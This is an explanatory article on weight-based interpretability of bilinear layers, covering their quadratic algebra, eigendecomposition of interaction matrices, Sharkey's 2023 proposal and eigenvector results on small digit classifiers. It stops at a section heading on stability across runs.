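# Weight-based interpretability of bilinear layers and polynomial networks

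## Bilinear layers and the problem they are meant to solve

A bilinear layer is a component of a neural network that multiplies two linear functions of its input. In symbols, it computes

D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)),

where x is the input, a vector of numbers; L, R and D are matrices of weights, which training sets; and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The layer can stand in for the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a language model that usually holds most of its weights. Its appeal lies in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Each output of a bilinear layer is a quadratic function of the input, and anyone who has L, R and D can work out the coefficients of that function without running the network. The MLPs in common use have no such coefficients, and researchers have struggled to say what they compute.

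### MLPs, the residual stream and mechanisms

A basic MLP layer has the form D σ(Lx). The matrix L maps the input x to a longer vector, whose entries are called hidden units or neurons. The function σ, called an elementwise nonlinearity, acts on each entry separately, and D combines the results into the output. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without the nonlinearity, D and L would merge into a single matrix, and a stack of such layers could compute only what a single layer can.

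Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with MLP layers. Attention moves information between positions in a text, while an MLP works on one position at a time. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each position as a "residual stream". At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding of a token (a word or piece of a word) and the outputs of all earlier layers. Layers take their input from the stream through one matrix and add their output to it through another. Multiplying the output matrix of one layer by the input matrix of a later one therefore shows how strongly the earlier layer's output affects the later layer's input.

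Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from such matrices what algorithm a network has learned. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) counts a network as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets people predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. The word "mechanism" has no settled definition. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses it for whatever takes a network from its input through its hidden activations (the numbers that flow between layers) to its output, and assumes little more than that a network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input.

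The induction head is a good example of a well-understood mechanism. It is an attention component that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Elhage and colleagues found it in two-layer transformers, traced it to particular products of weight matrices, and checked that it still worked on repeated strings of random tokens, which are unlike ordinary text.

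Elhage and colleagues managed this by studying transformers without MLPs. In an attention-only transformer, one can expand the product of layers into a sum of paths from input token to output token, where each path is a product of matrices. An MLP's elementwise nonlinearity blocks this expansion, and Elhage and colleagues called the omission of MLPs a major weakness of their work. MLPs make up about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the method could explain less than the remaining third because many attention heads interact with MLPs.

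### Why the weights of a ReLU unit are hard to read

The weight on an input to a ReLU unit does not by itself determine how much the input changes the unit's output. For example, the hidden unit h = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) has a weight of 1 on x₁. When x₂ is 0, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises h by 1. When x₂ is 0.25, the same change moves the sum inside the ReLU from −0.5 to 0.5, so h rises by 0.5. When x₂ is 1, the sum goes from −2 to −1 and h stays at 0.

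Tabulating how pairs of inputs interact, such as x₂ blocking x₁, instead of reading single weights is not enough either, because a third input can change the interaction. Let h = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃). When x₃ is 0, x₂ blocks x₁ as before. When x₃ is 2, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds exactly 1 to h whether x₂ is 0 or 1, so x₂ no longer blocks x₁. In a language model, the sum runs over hundreds or thousands of inputs, any of which can switch the interaction between two others on or off.

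Now replace the ReLU with a product of two sums:

(x₁ − 2x₂)(x₁ + x₂) = x₁² − x₁x₂ − 2x₂².

The effect of x₁ still depends on x₂, but a single number, the coefficient −1 on x₁x₂, describes how the two interact, and it comes straight from the weights. Adding x₃ to both sums introduces new terms without changing the −1. A bilinear unit therefore lets inputs interact only in pairs, each with a fixed strength, and adds up the results. An input of 768 numbers, a typical width for a small language model, gives 295,296 coefficients for every output, counting squares, so reading them all is impractical even though each can be read on its own.

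### GLU, SwiGLU and the bilinear layer

Multiplication came into language models as a form of gating. *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (Dauphin, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the gated linear unit (GLU), which multiplies one linear map of the input by the sigmoid of another. The sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so it acts as a gate that controls how much of the other factor passes through. When the gate is open, gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust weights, can pass through the linear factor without shrinking.

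Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, put the GLU into the transformer's MLP and tried other functions in place of the sigmoid. Using Swish, which multiplies a number by its own sigmoid and behaves like a smoothed ReLU, gives SwiGLU. Another variant, the bilinear layer, omits the function. Shazeer credits the idea of omitting it to Dauphin and colleagues, who attributed the layer to a 2007 paper by Andriy Mnih and Geoffrey Hinton, though multiplicative networks are older still.

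| Layer | Formula | Weight matrices |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU MLP | D ReLU(Lx) | 2 |
| GLU | D(sigmoid(Lx) ⊙ (Rx)) | 3 |
| SwiGLU | D(Swish(Lx) ⊙ (Rx)) | 3 |
| Bilinear | D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)) | 3 |

The extra matrix would make the gated layers larger than the ReLU MLP, so Shazeer cut their hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the sizes equal. The bilinear layer then predicted text better than the ReLU MLP and slightly worse than SwiGLU. SwiGLU is now widely used, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. Deleting Swish from SwiGLU's formula gives a bilinear layer. This change matters for analysis because a layer with Swish is not a polynomial and has no fixed pair coefficients.

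Despite its name, a bilinear layer is quadratic in its input. The name refers to the two-input form D((Lx) ⊙ (Ry)), which is linear in either vector when the other is fixed. The layer uses the same vector for both inputs, so doubling x quadruples the output, and x and −x give the same output. Bias terms, if the layer has them, add linear and constant parts. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) absorbs these terms by appending a constant 1 to the input, after which the same algebra applies.

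The natural container for all the coefficients is a tensor. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, and its order is how many it has: a vector has order one, a matrix order two. One contracts two tensors by multiplying entries and summing over a shared index. Matrix multiplication is the familiar case, as Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*. A bilinear layer corresponds to a tensor B of order three, with entries

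Bᵢⱼₖ = Σₐ Dᵢₐ Lₐⱼ Rₐₖ,

and output i of the layer is the sum of Bᵢⱼₖxⱼxₖ over all j and k. In words, Bᵢⱼₖ is the weight with which the product of inputs j and k enters output i. For a layer of the size Shazeer trained, B would have about 453 million entries, against 4.7 million in L, R and D together. Analysts therefore seldom write it out in full. They compute the part they need, such as the matrix of coefficients for one output, which eigendecomposition can then split into separate patterns.

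### Reading activations and reading weights

Most recent interpretability work has started from activations rather than weights. Its basic unit is the feature, a direction in a model's activation space that researchers take to stand for one property of the input, such as the text being in French. Researchers turned to directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation for this was superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, as long as few are active at once.

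Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small networks that researchers train on recorded activations to find such directions. The first half of an SAE turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The second half rebuilds the vector by adding up directions from a dictionary, each scaled by its number on the list. If training goes well, many of the directions have a recognizable meaning.

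The reconstruction is imperfect, sometimes badly so. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-4 in which replacing the real activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million directions made the model predict text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. The dictionary also depends on the training data. SAEs trained on general text tend to lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts have one. Even a perfect SAE would describe only what goes into a layer and what comes out, not how the layer turns one into the other. Pearce and colleagues make the same criticism. Existing methods for filling this gap mostly estimate influences from gradients on particular inputs, with weak guarantees that the estimates hold for other inputs.

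A weight-based method computes its results from the parameters alone. It aims to explain how a layer builds a feature, including on inputs that no test set contains. Data still matter because a large coefficient for two features that never occur together has no effect on the model's behavior in practice, and which features occur together cannot be determined from the weights of a single layer.

Researchers can also study a model's parameters without using bilinear layers. Bushnaq and colleagues work on an ordinary four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the originals, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them for each input and keeps its behavior when an adversary removes the others. The pieces are weights, but finding them requires training that runs the model on text, so the method is not strictly weight-based.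 Its advantage is that it works without changing the architecture.

Several groups have also begun to dispute that ordinary MLPs are so hard to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that one can describe neurons concisely and predict when they fire. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) goes furthest and argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread its early evidence for superposition.

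If this holds up, it weakens one reason for switching to bilinear layers, since existing models would be less opaque than they seemed. The arithmetic of the ReLU example still applies. A neuron can have a clear description even though its response to each input depends on all the others, and Arora and colleagues trace their circuits with gradients, which describe a model's behavior near particular inputs.

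### Sharkey's 2023 proposal

The suggestion that bilinear layers could help came from Lee Sharkey, then at the AI safety company Conjecture. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, is a short piece of theory with no experiments. Its main result is that the layer fits the framework Elhage and colleagues had built for attention-only models. Suppose the residual stream entering the MLP is e + a, where e is the token's embedding and a is what attention has added. The product then expands into four terms:

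D(Le ⊙ Re) + D(La ⊙ Re) + D(Le ⊙ Ra) + D(La ⊙ Ra).

The first term depends only on the current token, the middle two combine it with information that attention brought from elsewhere, and the last combines pieces of attention output with each other. Each term is a path that can be studied separately, as in the attention-only case. Sharkey worked this out for a one-layer transformer and left deeper ones as "lengthy exercises for the reader". The expansion also takes as given the attention pattern, the weights that determine which positions a token draws on. Softmax, a nonlinear function, computes that pattern, and the bilinear layer does not simplify this computation.

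The note also argues that it is easier to explain how bilinear layers construct features. The hidden vector of any MLP has the form m(x) ⊙ (Lx), where m(x) is a "modifier" that rescales each unit. For ReLU, m(x) is 1 where the unit is on and 0 where it is off. Explaining why the layer produces one feature and not another requires explaining m(x), but the only general way to get m(x) is to apply the nonlinearity and look at the result, which is circular. In a bilinear layer, the modifier is Lx, acting on Rx, so it is linear in the input. If the input is a sum of features, the output is therefore a sum of contributions from pairs of them. Sharkey calls such layers "additively pairwise nonlinear" and standard MLPs "fully nonlinear".

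The algebra is short and correct, but how much it helps depends on Sharkey's explicit assumption that people can understand linear maps of almost any size. Sharkey argues that if they cannot, mechanistic interpretability would fail even for large linear regressions. That seems fair, though a tensor with hundreds of millions of entries is a severe test of the assumption.

The larger hopes in the note are conjecture, and Sharkey labels the part on features as speculative. Some researchers suspected that a network might represent exponentially many features, too many to list. Sharkey answered with an analogy to software, where one can understand a program from its code without examining every possible run. Perhaps a bilinear layer builds its many features from a smaller set of default directions and modifiers, and people could learn that set. Sharkey proposes starting with the largest entries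 of the tensor, or with a tensor version of the singular value decomposition, and prioritizing pairs of features that often occur together.

Sharkey also hoped that the formulas would support stronger claims about safety, such as inferences about a model's behavior without running it, and that they might help predict which circuits emerge during training. The note demonstrates neither. The evidence that bilinear layers perform well came from models of roughly 120 million parameters, and Sharkey noted that he knew of no test at larger scale. He wrote that whether anyone could find understandable structure in the weights was "ultimately an empirical question". Pearce and colleagues, including Sharkey, investigated this the following year by training bilinear layers on images and text and decomposing the weights.

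## The interaction matrix and its eigendecomposition

Pearce and colleagues applied a decomposition that expresses any chosen output of a bilinear layer as a weighted sum of squares, with one direction in input space for each square. The derivation uses only matrix algebra and starts from a single hidden unit.

### From one hidden unit to the matrix Q

Each hidden unit of a bilinear layer has one row of L and one row of R. Call these vectors l and r. The unit outputs the product of the numbers lᵀx and rᵀx, and because lᵀx equals xᵀl,

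(lᵀx)(rᵀx) = xᵀ(l rᵀ)x.

The entry in row j and column k of the matrix l rᵀ is lⱼrₖ, the unit's coefficient for xⱼxₖ. For the unit (x₁ − 2x₂)(x₁ + x₂), l is (1, −2) and r is (1, 1), so l rᵀ has the rows (1, 1) and (−2, −2).

Each output of the layer is a sum of hidden units weighted by a row of D, so its coefficients are the same weighted sum of the matrices l rᵀ. The bilinear tensor B is the stack of these coefficient matrices, one for each output. Analysts usually care less about a single entry of the output vector than about a direction u in output space, such as the one that raises a classifier's score for some class. The coefficients of the output along u are

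Q = Σᵢ uᵢBᵢ = Lᵀ diag(Dᵀu) R,

where Bᵢ is the matrix for output i and diag(Dᵀu) is a diagonal matrix holding the weight of each hidden unit along u. The right-hand form lets a computer find Q without storing B. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) builds the same matrix under the name "task-specific interaction operator".

Q contains redundant numbers. Since x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same, only the sum Q₁₂ + Q₂₁ affects the output, not how it is divided between the two entries. To remove the redundancy, we can split Q into a symmetric part ½(Q + Qᵀ) and an antisymmetric part A = ½(Q − Qᵀ). Because xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx, which is −xᵀAx since Aᵀ = −A. A number that equals its own negative must be zero, so A contributes nothing to the output for any x.

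In the example, the symmetric part has rows (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, −2), and the antisymmetric part has rows (0, 1.5) and (−1.5, 0). The coefficient −1 on x₁x₂ is now split equally between the two off-diagonal entries of the symmetric part. For an input of 768 numbers, dropping the antisymmetric part A reduces the number of independent entries in Q from 589,824 to 295,296, the number of coefficients counted earlier. From here on, Q means the symmetric matrix.

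### Eigenvectors and their activations

An eigenvector of Q is a direction v that Q only rescales: Qv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. The spectral theorem guarantees that a symmetric matrix of real numbers has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other, all with real eigenvalues. Taking them to have length 1, one can write Q as the sum of the matrices λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ, and the output along u becomes

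xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢᵀx)².

Each term, called an eigenvector activation, is the squared projection of the input onto an eigenvector v, multiplied by its eigenvalue λ. The sign of λ determines whether the term can raise or lower the output. Each term involves only one eigenvector, so 768 eigenvectors and their eigenvalues replace the 295,296 pair coefficients.

The full sum is exactly what the layer computes. If most eigenvalues are close to zero, a few eigenvectors and their eigenvalues nearly reproduce Q. For any given rank, the terms with the largest absolute eigenvalues give the closest approximation to Q, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. Pearce and colleagues found this low-rank structure in small image classifiers.

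Neuroscientists interpreted quadratic functions this way well before interpretability researchers did. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, studied quadratic models of neurons in the visual cortex. They pointed out that the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the input of length 1 that maximizes the quadratic term. They also noted that the eigendecomposition defines an equivalent two-layer network whose hidden units compute vᵢᵀx and square it. A network with one input matrix and a squaring function can therefore compute any single output of a bilinear layer.

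According to *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026), the inputs that share an output value form an ellipsoid when all the eigenvalues have the same sign and a hyperboloid when the signs are mixed. The paper calls a sum of two squares a "conjunction detector" for its two directions, but the sum behaves more like an OR, because a large value along either direction is enough to make it large.

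The sign of an eigenvector, unlike that of its eigenvalue, is arbitrary because v and −v give the same (vᵀx)². Plots of eigenvectors therefore need a sign convention. In an earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) choose the sign that makes the positive part resemble the inputs with the highest activations.

Squaring also makes an eigenvector respond equally to a pattern and its negative. For example, if v = (1, −1)/√2 has eigenvalue 1, the activation is 0.5 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), but 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1), which is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two inputs. An eigenvector with one positive and one negative region therefore responds to "either region but not both".

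### Why a product gives two eigenvectors of opposite sign

The smallest example of an interaction is the product x₁x₂. Its matrix Q has zeros on the diagonal and 0.5 in the other two places. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 with eigenvalue 0.5 and (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalue −0.5, so

x₁x₂ = 0.5·((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − 0.5·((x₁ − x₂)/√2)².

At x = (2, 3) the activations are 6.25 and −0.25, which sum to 6. Other inputs show why the function needs both:

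| Input x | Activation of (1, 1)/√2 | Activation of (1, −1)/√2 | Output x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 6.25 | −0.25 | 6 |
| (5, 0) | 6.25 | −6.25 | 0 |
| (2, −3) | 0.25 | −6.25 | −6 |
| (−2, −3) | 6.25 | −0.25 | 6 |

The positive eigenvector measures the sum of the two inputs, so it gives the same value for (2, 3) and (5, 0). The negative eigenvector measures the difference between them, and its contribution cancels the positive one's when one input is zero. Together they work like an AND gate as long as neither input is negative, because two negative inputs also give a positive product, as the last row shows.

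Someone who looked only at the positive eigenvector would conclude that the output responds to x₁ or x₂ and miss that it needs both. The two eigenvalues here are equal in size, so sorting by size gives no reason to keep one over the other, and if a cutoff drops either one, the remaining term no longer computes the AND.

The pattern holds for every hidden unit. The symmetric part of l rᵀ has at most two nonzero eigenvalues,

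½(lᵀr + |l||r|) and ½(lᵀr − |l||r|),

where |l| is the length of l. Their eigenvectors point along the sum and the difference of l and r, after rescaling both to length 1. One eigenvalue is positive and the other negative unless l and r are parallel, in which case the unit is a plain square, possibly with a minus sign. For (x₁ − 2x₂)(x₁ + x₂) the eigenvalues are about 1.08 and −2.08.

One can also work backwards from eigenvectors to factors. *Quadratic Constraints for Local Stability Analysis of Quadratic Systems* (2022), a paper from outside machine learning, uses the identity that an eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ > 0 and an eigenvector w with eigenvalue −μ < 0 combine into a product of two linear functions, with weights √λ v + √μ w and √λ v − √μ w. An analyst who sees two large eigenvalues of opposite sign can use this formula to check whether the factors are easier to interpret than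 the eigenvectors. For x₁x₂, the factors are x₁ and x₂.

With more than one such pair, Q no longer determines the factors. For example, x₁² + x₂² − x₃² − x₄² equals both (x₁ + x₃)(x₁ − x₃) + (x₂ + x₄)(x₂ − x₄) and (x₁ + x₄)(x₁ − x₄) + (x₂ + x₃)(x₂ − x₃). So one cannot tell from Q alone which hidden units produced it.

### Biases

Without biases, a bilinear layer cannot output x₁ itself. Adding a bias to each factor removes this limit, and a hidden unit with biases b and c expands to

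(lᵀx + b)(rᵀx + c) = (lᵀx)(rᵀx) + (c lᵀx + b rᵀx) + bc.

Pearce and colleagues call the three parts the interaction, linear and constant terms. They append a constant 1 to the input so that one matrix holds all three. For example, (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 2) = x₁x₂ + 2x₁ + x₂ + 2. With the input (x₁, x₂, 1), l becomes (1, 0, 1) and r becomes (0, 1, 2), and Q has the rows (0, 0.5, 1), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5, 2). The upper left 2×2 block holds the interaction term, the bottom right entry holds the constant, and the rest of the last row and column each hold half of the linear term. The eigenvalues of Q are about 2.58 and −0.58, and the third is zero.

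An eigenvector of this larger matrix has an extra entry v₀, and its activation is λ(vᵀx + v₀)². The shift by v₀ breaks the symmetry between x and −x, so the layer can distinguish a pattern from its negative. The extra entry also makes the eigenvectors harder to interpret. The full eigenvectors are orthogonal, but their parts in the original input space generally are not. The top eigenvector also may not give the input that maximizes the output, because the appended input entry is fixed at 1.

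Berkes and Wiskott point out that the size of the input determines which term dominates. In the example, the interaction, linear and constant terms are 0.01, 0.3 and 2 at x = (0.1, 0.1), and 100, 30 and 2 at x = (10, 10). They recommend either comparing the terms at the input that maximizes the function or averaging the logarithm of their ratio over real inputs. One can safely interpret the eigenvectors of the quadratic part alone only when the linear term is small.

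Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because this did not harm performance, but they needed biases for a toy task in which the network had to compare a similarity with a threshold. A bilinear layer with biases can represent or approximate every logic gate on two inputs, but they found that training often produces purely quadratic patterns instead.

### Choosing an output direction

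Every Q depends on a direction u, and the weights of a single layer do not determine which u is worth studying. How simple the layer looks depends partly on this choice. Take a layer with two outputs, y₁ = x₁x₂ + x₃² and y₂ = x₁x₂ − x₃². The direction (1, 0) selects y₁, which has three nonzero eigenvalues (1, 0.5 and −0.5). The direction (1, 1) gives 2x₁x₂, which has two nonzero eigenvalues, and (1, −1) gives 2x₃², which has one.

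In a shallow classifier, the natural choice of u is an unembedding vector, the list of weights that turns the final activations into the score for one class. This choice has a flaw, because a classifier's probabilities depend only on differences between scores, and adding the same term to every score doesn't change them. Suppose two classes have the scores x₁x₂ + 10x₃² and 10x₃². The largest eigenvalue for the first class is 10, and its eigenvector points along x₃, but x₃ doesn't affect the decision because the difference between the scores is x₁x₂. For a two-class task, Pearce and colleagues decomposed the difference between the two scores.

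The same problem arose in a one-layer language model. When Pearce, Dooms and Rigg used the unembedding vector of "swim", the eigenvectors reflected grammar common to all verbs. After they subtracted the average vector of nine other verbs, such as "run" and "eat", most of the eigenvectors related to swimming. The middle layers of a deep model have no unembedding vectors, so researchers take directions from sparse autoencoders instead, which makes the analysis depend on data.

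Given enough directions to span the output space, the method loses nothing, since one can rebuild the whole tensor B from their matrices. With no directions at all, Pearce and colleagues fall back on a form of higher-order singular value decomposition (SVD). An ordinary SVD writes a matrix as a sum of terms, each made of a strength σ, an output pattern and an input pattern. To apply it to a tensor, they lay out each output's symmetric matrix as one long row and stack the rows. The SVD then gives

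B = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ ⊗ Qᵢ,

where each uᵢ is a direction in output space, each Qᵢ is an interaction matrix, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. The directions are at right angles to each other, as are the matrices when laid out as rows. Each Qᵢ then has eigenvectors of its own.

For the layer with outputs x₁x₂ + x₃² and x₁x₂ − x₃², the strongest SVD term has σ = √2 and pairs the output direction (1, −1)/√2 with x₃². The next has σ = 1 and pairs (1, 1)/√2 with x₁x₂. These are the two directions along which the layer is simplest, and the SVD finds them from the weights alone.

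Stacking the rows looks expensive, since the resulting matrix has as many entries as B, but there is a shortcut. The directions uᵢ are the eigenvectors of the much smaller matrix

½ D[(LLᵀ) ⊙ (RRᵀ) + (LRᵀ) ⊙ (RLᵀ)]Dᵀ,

and the σᵢ are the square roots of its eigenvalues. The higher-order SVD is therefore best seen as an automatic way to choose u, after which the analysis proceeds as before. It ranks directions by the total size of their coefficients, which need not match what matters to later layers or to people. On a digit classifier, Pearce and colleagues found the results no easier to interpret than those for individual digits, though they expect the technique to be more useful when there are many output classes.

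### Large eigenvalues and typical inputs

Truncating the list of eigenvectors gives the best low-rank approximation of Q. But an analyst wants to approximate the output on the inputs the model receives, and when those inputs are correlated, the best approximation of Q can differ sharply from the best approximation of the output.

The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue can account for little of the output's variance. For example, the output 2x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂² has the interaction matrix Q = [[2, −1], [−1, 2]]. Its eigenvectors are (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalue 3 and (1, 1)/√2 with eigenvalue 1. If both inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, they are usually close to each other, so the projection onto (1, −1)/√2 has a variance of only 0.1, while the projection onto (1, 1)/√2 has a variance of 1.9. Multiplying each variance by its eigenvalue gives average activations of 0.3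 and 1.9. If the inputs are also jointly normal, the eigenvector with eigenvalue 3 accounts for about 2% of the output's variance, but a rank-one approximation of Q would keep only that eigenvector.

Berkes and Wiskott, who modeled visual neurons, warn that the input that maximizes a quadratic function may be an artificial one that hardly ever occurs, in which case other inputs characterize the function better. They suggest checking whether the output at the maximizing input lies far outside the function's normal range, which would be a warning sign.

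Even without correlations, truncation is not quite optimal. Let E be the part of Q that a truncation leaves out. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the average squared error of the output is

2‖E‖² + (tr E)²,

where ‖E‖² is the sum of the squared entries of E and tr E is the sum of its diagonal, which equals the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. Choosing the largest eigenvalues minimizes the first part only. Suppose the eigenvalues are −1.1, 1 and 1, and there is room for one. Keeping −1.1 leaves an error of 8, while keeping a 1 leaves an error of 4.43, because the remaining activations partly cancel. Adding a constant to the approximation removes the second part of the error and makes the usual truncation the best choice again.

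For normally distributed inputs, one can calculate the error from the weights and the input statistics without running the model. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) generalizes this to polynomial models of higher degree and shows that the expected inner product of two models' outputs equals an inner product of their weights. Real activations are not normally distributed, so the result is only approximate for them.

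A partial remedy is to decompose C^½QC^½ instead of Q, where C is the covariance matrix of the inputs. In the example with correlated inputs, the eigenvalues of this matrix are 0.3 and 1.9, which puts the two directions in the right order. However, the method is no longer strictly weight-based, because C comes from data. Sharkey had made a related point in the 2023 note, that the main directions in a layer's output depend on its inputs as well as its weights, and suggested choosing directions by independent component analysis, a method for finding projections of the data that are as statistically independent as possible.

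Eigenvectors can also be misleading when inputs never occur together. If x₁ and x₂ are never both nonzero, the product x₁x₂ is zero on all the data, yet its two eigenvectors have sizable activations that always cancel. On this data, x₁² + x₂² and (x₁ + x₂)² also give identical outputs. Computing (x₁ + x₂)² takes one hidden unit instead of two, so training may well favor it, producing a single eigenvector, (1, 1)/√2, that represents two unrelated inputs. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg expected this in language models, where most features are absent most of the time. They illustrated it with hypothetical digit images that each fill only one quadrant, where one eigenvector would probably contain a separate pattern for each quadrant.

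### Orthogonality and uniqueness

By the spectral theorem, Q has orthogonal eigenvectors even when the model's features are not orthogonal. For example, suppose a layer has two hidden units that compute (aᵀx)² and (bᵀx)², with a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), and outputs their sum. Q then has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Its eigenvectors are (2, 1)/√5, with eigenvalue 1.6, and (1, −2)/√5, with eigenvalue 0.4. They point along a + b and a − b, so neither matches a or b. In this case, an analyst could identify the features better from the rows of L and R.

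However, Q gives no reason to prefer a and b over other pairs. Multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue and rotating the resulting pair by 45 degrees gives a and b, but rotating by any other angle gives another pair whose squares add up to the same function. Berkes and Wiskott state that the squares are unique up to one rotation or reflection of the positive group and another of the negative group. The freedom is wider than that, because positive and negative squares can also mix. For example, x₁² − x₂² equals (1.25x₁ + 0.75x₂)² − (0.75x₁ + 1.25x₂)². Only orthogonality distinguishes the eigenvectors from the other choices, and it is a mathematical convenience, not evidence that the network uses those directions.

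The layer's other outputs can supply the missing evidence. Suppose a second output computes (aᵀx)² − (bᵀx)². Its eigenvectors are (3, −1)/√10 and (1, 3)/√10, which differ from a and b and from the eigenvectors of the first output. Adding the two interaction matrices gives 2aaᵀ, whose only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is a, and subtracting them isolates b. Decomposing each output separately misses this shared structure. Pearce and colleagues suggest applying sparse dictionary learning, which includes methods such as sparse autoencoders, to the whole bilinear tensor so that the directions don't have to be orthogonal.

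When two eigenvalues are equal, even requiring orthogonal eigenvectors does not make them unique. For x₁² + x₂², any two directions at right angles are eigenvectors. At x = (3, 4), the coordinate axes give activations of 9 and 16, while the directions (3, 4)/5 and (4, −3)/5 give 25 and 0. Both pairs add up to 25, but they would lead to different accounts of what the layer responded to. When eigenvalues are nearly equal, the eigenvectors are sensitive to small changes in the matrix. If the matrix has 1.001 and 0.999 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, its eigenvectors are the coordinate axes. If it has 1 in both diagonal entries and 0.001 in the other two, they are rotated by 45 degrees. Two training runs could therefore produce almost the same function but quite different eigenvectors.

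The plane that the two eigenvectors span remains stable. One of Berkes and Wiskott's model neurons has top eigenvalues of 6.56 and 6.54. Both eigenvectors are patches of parallel stripes, with one shifted by a quarter of a cycle relative to the other. Any combination of the two with the same length produces nearly the same response. Both eigenvectors are therefore needed to see that the neuron responds to stripes of a certain orientation wherever the light and dark bands fall.

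Berkes and Wiskott conclude that only the eigenvectors with the largest positive and the largest negative eigenvalue should be interpreted as features, and that the others describe ways to alter the best input with little effect on the output. Turning from the top eigenvector v₁ by an angle α toward another eigenvector vᵢ changes the output from λ₁ to λ₁cos²α + λᵢsin²α, so the output falls slowly if λᵢ is close to λ₁. An eigenvector that looks like noise when plotted may bend a line or change its width when added to v₁.

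Pearce and colleagues display and interpret several eigenvectors per output, which goes against this advice. This is defensible for measuring how much each direction adds to the output, because the activations are exact and sum to the total. The algebra does not support the further claim that each eigenvector is a separate concept the network has learned.

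## Mechanisms read from the weights of small models

Pearce and colleagues first tried the eigendecomposition on image classifiers, where one can draw an eigenvector as a picture. Their main model classifies MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A linear embedding maps the 784 pixels to 512 numbers, one bilinear layer turns these into another 512, and a linear head produces a score for each of the ten digits. They also trained a classifier on Fashion-MNIST, which has ten kinds of clothing. They decomposed the interaction matrix for each class's unembedding vector and mapped the eigenvectors back to pixels through the embedding weights.

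### What the eigenvectors look like

For digits, the eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue usually shows either one characteristic stroke or something close to a typical whole digit. For the digit 5, the leading positive eigenvalues are between 0.10 and 0.14. The first two eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. On Fashion-MNIST, the eigenvectors mostly pick out local edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. Squaring suits edges because an edge is bright on only one side.

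Pearce and colleagues concede that the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues are less intuitive. For the digit 5, one of them responds to an upward curve in the top right, where a 5 should have a horizontal stroke. For the digit 4, the leading one covers a stroke that would turn the 4 into a 9. These eigenvectors are still important. The largest negative eigenvalue for the digit 5, −0.18, is larger in magnitude than any positive one. In one case study, a badly drawn 5 activated the positive eigenvectors of 5, 6 and 8 about equally, and the model classified it correctly only because the negative eigenvectors suppressed 5 the least.

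Interpreting an eigenvector on its own is also risky. In the earlier workshop paper by Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, the three images that most activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, so it probably cancels this mistake. Another positive eigenvector for the digit 1 contained 1s of different slants in its positive and negative regions.

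The claim that the eigenvectors are interpretable rests mostly on the researchers' visual judgment. An eigenvector's resemblance to a digit is weak evidence, since even the weights of a linear classifier trained on MNIST can look like blurry digits. A large eigenvalue may also come from a term that all the digit scores share.

The higher-order SVD of the same model did not require choosing a class. Its strongest output direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal line, mainly 5. The second strongest direction separated digits by the orientation of their top stroke.

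### Stability across runs and truncation

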